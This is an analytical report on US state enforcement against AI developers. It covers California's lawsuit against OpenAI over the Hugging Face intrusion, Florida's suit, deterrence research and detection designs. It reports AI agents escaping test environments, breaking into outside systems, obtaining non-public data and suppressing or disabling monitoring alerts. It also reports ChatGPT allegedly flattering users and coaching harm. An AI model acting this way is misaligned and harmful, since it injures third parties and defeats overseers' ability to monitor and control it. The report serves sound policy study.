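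Many state cases end in a settlement. In a strong settlement, a judge turns the terms into a court order and an outside monitor checks whether the company follows them. Volkswagen accepted an independent monitor for three years when it pleaded guilty in 2017. A settlement can require things that no statute does, such as regular inspections of a developer's test environment, but only if the company agrees.

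California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a binding agreement with OpenAI before the intrusion, which he negotiated in 2025 while reviewing the company's restructuring. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico article. An internal committee doesn't give the state an independent view of the company, and this one did not prevent the intrusion.

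### California's investigation of OpenAI

Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the intrusion by 6 September 2026. He told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so informal inquiries probably began in July. His office later widened the investigation to other cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* dates the California attorney general's statement about the subpoena to Wednesday 30 September, but Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, reports that he revealed it on Thursday 1 October.

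California Attorney General Bonta most likely served the investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he served it "yesterday". The web page's publication time is late on 30 September, which would point to the 29th. But the text also places the September announcement of the investigation "last month", so his office evidently meant it to appear in October.

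OpenAI responded that it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information, but less than seven weeks later the state accused it of obstruction. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had also not answered his office's detailed questions about the incidents.

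OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report the company commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the internal logs and emails that investigators want. OpenAI did give the state at least one important fact when it admitted to more than 80 losses of control. Bonta also sued only 47 days after the probable date of the September subpoena, and lawyers can easily spend that long negotiating the scope of a broad subpoena. Some questions may have been older, though, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

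Bonta does not appear to have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas before he sued. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the same records, because OpenAI will have to answer to a judge if it withholds evidence.

### What California must prove

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state brings one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

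The unfair competition claim is largely about what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, then broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the intrusion, ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. To win on this point, the state must identify specific statements and show that they were likely to deceive people, but it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive. OpenAI could reply that the statements were accurate when it made them, or too general to mislead.

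The state also alleges under this law that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The obvious basis for calling this "unlawful" is California's computer-crime statute, but that statute mostly covers people who enter a system knowingly. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face told it, so it could argue that it did not know at the time. The state's best response would be evidence that OpenAI had noticed earlier escapes and kept testing.

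For public nuisance, the state must prove several things:

- OpenAI's conduct harmed people or interfered with their use of property.
- It affected a community or a considerable number of people at the same time.
- The harm was substantial, and serious enough to outweigh the social value of the conduct.
- OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

Whether OpenAI knew of the danger is likely to matter too. In the 2017 lead paint case, the court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted their paint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models that "it knew to be dangerous" in an environment the models could exploit. He also alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and those warnings could help the state show that OpenAI knew of the danger.

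The state will probably find it harder to show that enough people suffered. The best-documented victim is one company, and several others the state lists are outside California, including Australian government websites. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could threaten almost anything that runs on a computer or connects to the internet. Courts have long treated a dangerous condition, such as a large store of explosives near homes, as a possible nuisance before an accident happens. The state would have to convince a judge that testing a model under poor controls is similar, and that the danger is more than speculative.

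The deception claim therefore looks stronger, because it rests on OpenAI's own words and records and needs no new interpretation of nuisance law. But winning on deception alone might lead to a narrow order, since OpenAI could in principle comply by making more modest statements about its safety without changing its test environment.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta seeks orders that would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He has also asked for civil penalties and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. A judge who granted the orders would need to define a "secure" environment precisely enough for OpenAI to know what would violate them. The judge would probably have to rely on expert witnesses or appoint a monitor, because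 neither the Unfair Competition Law nor nuisance law contains a technical standard for testing AI.

### Why the suit may not rely on SB 53

The title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the opening paragraphs nor the main news reports on the suit mention SB 53. That law was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so its start date can't explain the omission. The state could still use it indirectly, by alleging that OpenAI violated SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law's "unlawful" ground. Bonta does not appear to have explained his choice publicly, but the text of SB 53 suggests several reasons.

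The most convincing explanation for Bonta's use of other laws is that SB 53 provides for a civil penalty for breaking its safety duties but does not mention an injunction. Bonta is trying to change how OpenAI tests its models, and both laws on his title page let a court order a company to stop a harmful practice.

Each possible violation of SB 53 would also be hard to prove. If Attorney General Bonta claimed that OpenAI had failed to report a critical safety incident, the company could quote Cal OES's public statement that the intrusion fell below the threshold. He isn't bound by that view, but it would be awkward for one state office to seek penalties for failing to file a report that another had said was unnecessary.

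A claim that OpenAI departed from its published safety framework would avoid this problem. Bonta alleges that the company broke its "own internal policies", but SB 53 makes a developer liable only for departing from the framework, and those policies may be separate from it. The framework's wording could also be flexible enough to excuse OpenAI. The company had already defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling part of the framework ambiguous.

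SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, but more narrowly than the Unfair Competition Law. It covers statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A general assurance that tests take place in a secure environment might fall outside SB 53 or qualify for the exemption.

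Bonta can still ask to add an SB 53 claim if OpenAI's records show that it clearly departed from its framework.

### Whether California singled OpenAI out

OpenAI's main public response is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). This objection has some merit, because Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three real organisations, and California has not sued Anthropic.

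This argument is weak as a legal defence, though. A company can't usually escape a lawsuit because the state hasn't sued others that did the same thing. It would have to show that the state singled it out for an improper reason, such as to punish its political speech.

California also had reasons to start with OpenAI. The Hugging Face intrusion was the most public incident and involved hundreds of agents, and by OpenAI's own account, the company did not notice it until the victim raised the alarm. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI in particular promised. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he finds similar conduct at Anthropic and does not act, OpenAI's complaint will look more justified.

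The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

### Florida's attempt to halt new models

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI's role after prosecutors reviewed the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT allegedly gave him advice as he planned the attack, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

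Attorney General James Uthmeier followed with a civil suit on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts. Four allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the rest cover negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product, hid its risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

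The product liability counts could be the most important because Florida might not need to prove that OpenAI was careless. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Florida would still have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product and not a service, and that a defect in it caused harm. OpenAI could also argue that such claims belong to the injured people, not to the state. The Florida Attorney General's Office asserts in the complaint that it may bring them in the public interest.

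On 28 September, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reports that he wanted the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent safeguards and outside approval. He also asked the judge to ban OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, limit its collection of data from children under 13, and end features that prolong conversations or make the chatbot seem human.

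Uthmeier relied heavily on statements by people in the industry. Altman and other executives had said AI was advancing so fast that countries needed to work together on safety. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI was in effect asking the government to restrain it, and that Florida was answering the request. But an executive who calls for rules that bind every developer hasn't agreed to an order that binds only his own company. OpenAI made a similar point when it called for policies that apply to the whole industry.

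A Florida judge will normally ask whether the state is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, whether money or another remedy would be enough, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier's requests about children fit his June complaint well. His request to halt development fits less well, because the complaint was about harm ChatGPT did to its users, while the halt would apply to models nobody outside OpenAI has used.

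The halt would also reach far beyond Florida. OpenAI could stop offering ChatGPT to children in Florida alone, but it couldn't limit a halt in model development to one state. A county judge may hesitate to stop a San Francisco company from developing its main products, especially when no official body could give the approval Uthmeier wants.

OpenAI had announced three days before the motion that it was pausing training of its most capable models. The pause makes an immediate order look less urgent, but OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a judgement it would make itself.

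The judge had not ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and no later ruling seems to be public. Even a partial order would be stronger than anything California has obtained. Bonta calls the lack of controls "a real and urgent concern", but he does not appear to have asked for a temporary injunction of his own. If he waits for a final judgment, OpenAI could train several more generations of models before a court orders any change.

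### Grok's images and ChatGPT's users

The action against xAI concerned images that were already public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to sexualize photographs of real women and children, and Grok often posted the results publicly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January 2026. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand to stop the creation and distribution of such images.

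X announced within the same week that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Regulators in several other countries were also pressing the company, so Bonta's investigation was probably only one reason for the change. In October, his office still described the case as an investigation he had opened, and he does not appear to have sued xAI over the images. Penalties for past harm may be hard to collect once a company has stopped the conduct and public attention has moved on.

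The images fell far outside SB 53, which covers catastrophes, but California was able to act under state laws on sexual images and unfair business practices. Investigators also had a simpler task than in the OpenAI case, because an image is itself good evidence of what the model did.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also focused on users. Their lawsuits, filed in courts across the country, allege that ChatGPT coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports further allegations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and pretended to be compassionate. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

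A much larger group, a coalition of 42 attorneys general, had already been investigating these subjects. New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on the coalition's behalf on 12 June. According to Lyn, it covered advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and older people, and "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It isn't clear how much the eight suits drew on OpenAI's answers.

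A coalition lets small offices share lawyers and experts, and the company can answer one subpoena instead of 42. States that sue separately can use their own laws and avoid depending on one judge. But courts may then reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and OpenAI could face orders that are hard to reconcile.

### How long the states took

The table compares the three cases that began with an identifiable event.

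| | California and OpenAI | Florida and OpenAI | California and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Intrusion from 9 July 2026 | Shooting on 17 April 2025 | Images from late December 2025 |
| How the failure came to light | The victim detected it and announced it | Prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's chats | Users and victims saw the images on X |
| Investigation | By 6 September 2026 | April 2026 | 14 January 2026 |
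| Lawsuit | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 | None known |
| Event to investigation | At most 59 days | About a year | About three weeks |
| Event to lawsuit | 130 days | 410 days | Not applicable |

California sued OpenAI quickly for a case of this complexity. By comparison, Bonta's office sued the genetic testing company 23andMe in May 2026 over a 2023 data breach, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions' Data* (2026). In the OpenAI case, investigators could start from detailed public accounts by the victim, the company and METR. The state also sued before it had most of the information it wanted, so it will do some of the usual pre-lawsuit work after filing.

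Florida sued less than three months after opening its criminal investigation. Most of the 410 days passed between the shooting and the decision to investigate OpenAI, so the total is a less useful measure of how fast the office worked.

None of these investigations is known to have started with a developer's report to the state or a tip from an employee. In each case, evidence of the failure existed outside the company, so the times in the table do not show how long a state would take to act on a failure without such evidence.

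They also exclude the time before anyone outside the company knows. Reuters reports that AI developers have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face intrusion. California opened its formal investigation only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the later intrusion.

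## Whether penalties change what companies do

A state that wins a case against an AI developer can usually collect a penalty. The money matters less than whether the prospect of paying it makes that developer and its competitors more careful.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule when

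gain from the violation > p × F

Here p is the probability that the state detects and punishes the violation, and F is the size of the penalty. Multiplying them gives the expected penalty, which is the average amount the company would pay per violation if it committed many.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. Nobody knows how likely an AI developer is to be penalized for a violation, but if the chance were one in three, the expected penalty would be at most about $333,000.

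If a new model raised this company's revenue by 1%, releasing it a day earlier would bring in about $1.1 million. The company would then gain financially by skipping a safety test that delayed the release by more than about seven hours. Revenue isn't profit, so the real break-even delay would be longer. Releasing the model a week earlier would bring in about $7.7 million, and the penalty would have to be about $23 million to outweigh that.

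Becker's simple model leaves out consequences that could matter more than the fine. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) mentions bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. An AI developer might also lose investors or customers, and a court order could delay its next model for months.

SB 53 also imposes no personal liability. Its penalties are civil and the company pays them, so a manager whose bonus depends on a release date may care even less about the penalty than the model predicts. By contrast, Shimshack and Ward note that employees who deliberately falsify water-pollution reports can go to jail, which gives them a strong reason to report truthfully.

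### How courts count violations

A court would have to find 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 each, to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so judges decide case by case, and how they count can affect the total penalty far more than the $2,500 limit does.

In California's pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson, filed in 2016, counting every misleading communication as a separate violation led to a penalty of about $302 million. After a nine-week trial, the judge found that the company's subsidiary Ethicon had knowingly hidden or played down the implants' risks, which include chronic pain. His count under the Unfair Competition Law included 35,343 sets of instructions for the implants, 41,277 printed items for doctors and 29,011 visits to the company's website, according to the California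 Court of Appeal's *People of the State of California v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022).

The judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's false advertising law. Penalties under the two laws add together, so he could penalise the same brochure under both. He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

Johnson & Johnson argued that violations should be counted by the day, which would have brought the penalty to only about $9 million for ten years of daily violations under both laws, at $1,250 each. The Court of Appeal accepted the judge's method but removed nearly $42 million for sales conversations and events, because the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said.

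Courts don't always count violations in the way that produces the largest penalty. In a 1979 case, *People v. Superior Court (Olson)*, a real estate agent placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers on eight occasions. Prosecutors wanted to count violations by the number of people the advertisement reached. The court refused, noting that the circulation of the Los Angeles Times alone could produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law.

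The same choice could determine how much OpenAI pays. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. The table shows how the maximum penalty would vary by category if a court accepted every item in a category as a violation.

| What the court might count | Number | Maximum for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
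| Agents that allegedly joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Actions that Hugging Face reconstructed | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Views of a misleading web page about safety (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The state hasn't proved any of these violations, and a court may well reject some of the categories. But the table suggests that OpenAI's public statements could cost it much more than the agents' actions, because a statement can reach millions of people.

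A judge would probably resist a total in the billions and can set a lower penalty per violation. The Unfair Competition Law lets judges consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford. The judge in the mesh case noted that $344 million was less than 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion.

Under SB 53, if a developer departs from its safety framework in 30 test runs, a court could find one violation or 30, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $30 million.

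### What fines did at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using data from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the researchers could see violations that no inspector had found. When a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. The statewide reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year.

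Regulators imposed only 24 of these fines, most of them small, while the mills recorded 423 violations. The fines averaged $48,000, or about $2,700 when spread across all the violations, yet only about 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month. Unless a violation saved a mill very little, managers must have feared something besides the average fine.

Shimshack and Ward argue that managers don't know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from what happens to their neighbours. A fine raises everyone's estimate of p, even if F is modest. The size of the fine seemed to matter less: a 1% larger fine went with 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling it would cut violations by only about 7%. (That estimate also partly reflects the difference between fining and not fining.)

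Violations might have fallen anyway if regulators tended to impose fines during unusually bad spells. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because bad spells at a mill faded within about three months, while regulators took more than five months on average to impose a fine. Still, there were only 24 fines, and only eight of the 23 regulatory authorities imposed any.

### Publicity about unsafe workplaces

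In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but after 2009 it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so companies couldn't easily have tried to stay below it.

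Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how other workplaces reacted. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and to fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect. In a 2017 draft, he had estimated 40 or more under conservative assumptions, so the number of inspections needed to match a press release is much less certain than the benefit of publicity.

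Some companies seem to have feared the publicity more than the fine. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA this about their clients, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that publicity improved workplaces where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. This is probably because workers with more bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions.

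### Heavier penalties for repeat offenders

A regulator can also threaten to punish repeat violations more harshly. For air pollution, the EPA labels some plants "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines until the plant fixes its problems. In a working paper, Blundell and colleagues (2018) describe a Texas oil refinery that received this label after a leak in 2011. When it had another small release the next year, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control and lost the label in 2013.

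*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how plants decide when to invest in pollution control. The working paper used more than two million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013. The published study estimated that without escalating enforcement, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its actual level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

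These figures come from simulations, so they depend on whether the model describes plants correctly, but the explanation for them is plausible. A plant that has already broken the rules can avoid large future fines by investing now, so the regulator can change the plant's behaviour without collecting much money. According to the working paper, making the escalation steeper would have added little.

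In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty triples to $3 million after the first violation. California has no such increase. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is still only about 39 minutes of revenue. The New York and Illinois laws also don't automatically bring closer inspection after a violation, as the EPA's system does.

### Fines and court orders for a few very rich companies

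The finding that penalizing one company deters others is probably the part of this research that applies best to AI developers. There are so few large developers that all of them would hear about the first SB 53 penalty and learn that the state was willing to use the law. They would learn less than the paper mills did, though, because the statute limits penalties to $1 million per violation, while a mill might worry about how high the next fine could go.

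*When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills in the 1980s, found that mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections, but more to other enforcement actions, than mills owned by smaller companies. This suggests that inspections alone may not be enough to change what large companies do, though the paper companies of the 1980s were very different from an AI developer like OpenAI.

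Publicity may help most with failures that the public doesn't know about, such as a skipped safety test. Another press release about the Hugging Face intrusion would add little to months of news coverage. AI researchers rarely have unions, but they can often find work at a competitor, so they might be able to put pressure on their employer as a union would. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

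Escalating penalties suit an industry in which the state deals with the same few companies every year, but they would work only if the largest penalty were large enough to matter to those companies.

For companies this rich, court orders probably matter more than fines of the size in SB 53. A company can treat a $1 million penalty as a cost of doing business, but an order to isolate its test environment forces it to change the tests or risk punishment for contempt. In the mesh case, the Court of Appeal described an injunction as the primary way the Unfair Competition Law protects consumers. Restrictions also seem to have mattered more than fines in the Cruise and Volkswagen cases. Losing permits hurt Cruise much more than its fines did, and Volkswagen admitted cheating once it could not get its new cars approved.

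Some evidence from the paper mills counts against this view. Shimshack and Ward could not detect any effect from formal enforcement without a fine, including administrative orders. They had only 44 such actions to study, and many probably required less than a court would require of an AI developer, but the result is a reason to doubt the value of orders that a company can ignore without penalty.

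An order also works only if someone checks whether the company obeys. In Becker's model, a penalty deters a developer less if it expects nobody to notice a breach. The monitor would need its own evidence, because the developer's systems may be unreliable. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

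The state may not get an order even if it wins. The judge in the mesh case refused one, partly because Ethicon had already improved some of its instructions and was changing its labels under a settlement with other states. OpenAI could make a similar argument, since it says it is moving its tests to "more isolated" environments, according to the Los Angeles Times. A large penalty would still matter then, because it can punish conduct that has stopped.

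A penalty may arrive too late to influence the people who made the decisions. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the mesh trial ended in 2019 and the judge ruled in January 2020. The appeal ended in April 2022, almost six years after the state sued. Managers who expect to change jobs before a case ends have less reason to worry about the outcome.

### Whether heavy penalties would drive developers away

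Heavier penalties could drive developers out of California, or slow careful ones without stopping reckless ones. Governor Newsom vetoed the state's stricter 2024 bill because he found it overly burdensome, according to Kumayama, Levi and colleagues in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. There is some evidence for this concern from older industries. Studies reviewed by Shimshack and Ward found that companies moved production towards states with weaker environmental rules, and that steel mills facing heavier enforcement were more likely to close.

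An AI developer would find it harder than a paper mill to escape state penalties by moving. A mill answers to the state where it releases its waste and can sell its paper anywhere. But California's Unfair Competition Law can reach an out-of-state company that misleads Californians, and Johnson & Johnson owed the $302 million penalty even though its headquarters is in New Jersey. A developer would have to give up Californian customers to avoid the same risk. Moving might protect it better from an order about how it runs tests, since another state's courts could be less willing to impose one.

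A $1 million penalty is far too small to justify moving a company. Developers would have more reason to move if a court could impose billions of dollars in penalties or halt their training for months, particularly if less careful competitors kept training.

Careful developers might slow down because regulators and courts make mistakes. Suppose a developer has followed the rules but sees a 2% chance that a court will wrongly penalise it over a release. A $1 million penalty would cost it $20,000 on average, which it can ignore, but a $1 billion penalty would cost it $20 million on average, and it might delay a safe model or promise less in its framework.

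The best reply is to reserve the largest penalties for companies that knowingly break the rules or hide what they did. SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements is a small step in this direction. Legislators could also replace the $1 million limit with a share of revenue. A limit of 1% would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $400 million for a company with $40 billion. At a one-in-three chance of punishment, the larger company's expected penalty could reach $133 million, far more than the $7.7 million it would gain from releasing a model a week early.

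## Institutional designs that would detect more

A state that wants to catch more safety failures has to decide where to spend its money. Take an invented state that learns of failures in three ways. Company reports reveal 20% of all failures, employees' tips 15% and outsiders 10%. Assume that these channels are independent, so a failure that companies hide is just as likely as any other to come up in a tip. Multiplying the shares that the channels miss gives the share that all three miss, and the state catches the rest:

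share caught = 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 38.8%

If the state pursues half of what it catches, 19.4% of all failures lead to action.

Doubling company reporting, the best channel, to 40% of failures would raise that figure to 27.1%. Pursuing 90% of detected failures, without improving any channel, would raise it to 34.9%. This state should probably improve its follow-up before it looks for more reports, unless the extra investigators would cost far more than better reporting.

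Overlap between channels can reverse that advice. The table compares independent channels with two extremes: complete overlap, where employees and outsiders find only failures that companies also report, and no overlap, where no two channels find the same failure.

| | Caught | Acted on now | Acted on if the best channel doubles | Acted on if the state pursues 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
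| Independent channels | 38.8% | 19.4% | 27.1% | 34.9% |
| No overlap | 45% | 22.5% | 32.5% | 40.5% |

Detection channels probably overlap more than they would if they were independent, because a blatant failure tends to show up in all of them. Some overlap is useful, since staff are more likely to believe a tip when a company report describes the same event. But a state that wants to detect more failures should look for a channel that reveals ones the others miss.

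No state knows what share of safety failures it detects or what share of reports it pursues. Officials can estimate the share of reports they pursue from their own files, so follow-up is easier to check than detection.

### What California is considering

California may soon adopt some of the designs discussed below. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws, including measures from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He released the recommendations on 18 November, but none of them is law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan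 to stop rogue AI*).

One of the easiest changes would be to redefine a critical safety incident. The September order called for a definition that includes losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the November recommendations would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Under such a definition, Cal OES might have learned within days of many of the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI admitted to investigators. The state would still miss any incident that the developer failed to notice.

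The plan would also let officials halt a model that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, such an order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Cal OES would have to investigate after each order. The shutdown power could help detection only indirectly, by making a developer answer questions faster, as Volkswagen did when threatened with losing approval for its 2016 cars.

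### Rewards for insiders

A reward programme aims to get employees to report failures they would otherwise keep to themselves. Evidence from fraud cases suggests that rewards bring in more tips without swamping investigators with worthless ones. There is also a precedent for rewarding safety reports. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. The reward was so large because he received a percentage of what the government collected, and Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had agreed to large penalties. It was about 24 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

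A state with small penalties could pay a fixed sum instead. The employee in the earlier example expects to lose $300,000 in equity by reporting. If the state pursues half of such tips and wins half of the cases it pursues, the employee has a 25% chance of a reward. The reward would have to be at least $1.2 million to match the expected loss. If five large developers shared the cost of one such reward a year, each would pay $240,000 a year.

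Some states already run small programmes of this kind. Utah and Indiana can pay people whose tips lead to penalties for securities fraud. These programmes show that a state can administer rewards, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI researcher would respond to one.

Rewards can also cause delay. If the reward grows with the penalty, an employee gains by waiting until a small failure becomes a large one. A reward that starts at a set amount and shrinks with each month the employee waits to report would reduce this problem. The programme would fail more completely if nobody at the state office could understand the tips.

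Extending whistleblower protection to more people may be a better first step, because it costs the state very little. The November recommendations would protect contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. That would cover many of the people whose job is to attack models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says some European countries also give potential whistleblowers independent advice about whether the law covers their concern. Employees in California could use such advice, because it is hard to tell who is a "covered employee" and which dangers count as catastrophic.

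### A recorded decision on every tip

With better tip handling, an office would drop fewer true reports. After the Madoff scandal, the SEC opened an Office of Market Intelligence in 2010 to sort tips, and in 2011 it began logging tips, complaints and referrals from all its offices in one searchable system. Staff must enter a tip within a set time, and the system records who is responsible for it and what they decided. Two teams looking at the same financier would now be much more likely to find each other's work.

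A log can't make staff take on difficult cases, though. SEC examiners in Fort Worth examined the financier Allen Stanford's business four times between 1997 and 2004 and suspected a Ponzi scheme each time, but the SEC did not sue him until 2009. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that managers in Fort Worth believed the agency judged them by how many cases they brought, so they discouraged novel or complex ones. Most AI cases will be novel and complex. A deadline could make matters worse if staff learned to meet it by closing the hardest cases.

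The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires state agencies to investigate the most serious complaints about nursing homes within days. In 2017 the inspector general of the federal health department found that most states usually met the deadlines and that a few states accounted for much of the lateness. Deadlines therefore seem workable for state agencies, and they let federal officials see which states are falling behind, though not whether the investigations were any good.

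No study seems to have measured whether the SEC now pursues a larger share of true tips. In fiscal year 2024 it received about 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals and brought 583 enforcement actions, some of which began in other ways. Most people who contact the SEC will never see their report lead to a case.

A state AI office would handle far fewer reports, although New York's must accept them from the public as well as from developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If an office received 50 reports a year and spent two hours recording each decision and its reasons, the task would take about 13 working days. If it rejected 37 of them after a quick check, a colleague who had not seen the first decisions could reread all 37 in less than two months, at a day each. This would give staff some of the feedback on their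 judgement that they otherwise lack, and would cost less than one full investigation.

These reviews work only if the readers can recognise a serious technical problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative recommends that offices either employ people with that expertise or have the money and the legal right to consult independent experts quickly.

### Shared reports and joint examinations

From January 2027, three states will receive incident reports about largely the same companies. If they don't share these reports, California officials might read that a developer's agents escaped once, while New York officials receive a tip that nobody fixed the cause. Sharing could help officials connect the two reports, and could let small offices jointly examine a company that none of them could examine alone.

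State insurance regulators already divide work this way. An insurer's home state examines its finances, and other states generally accept the results if the home state meets standards the regulators agreed on through their national association. For a group of insurers based in several states, one state takes the lead. Mortgage regulators go further by taking licence applications through a national system and organising joint examinations through a Multistate Mortgage Committee.

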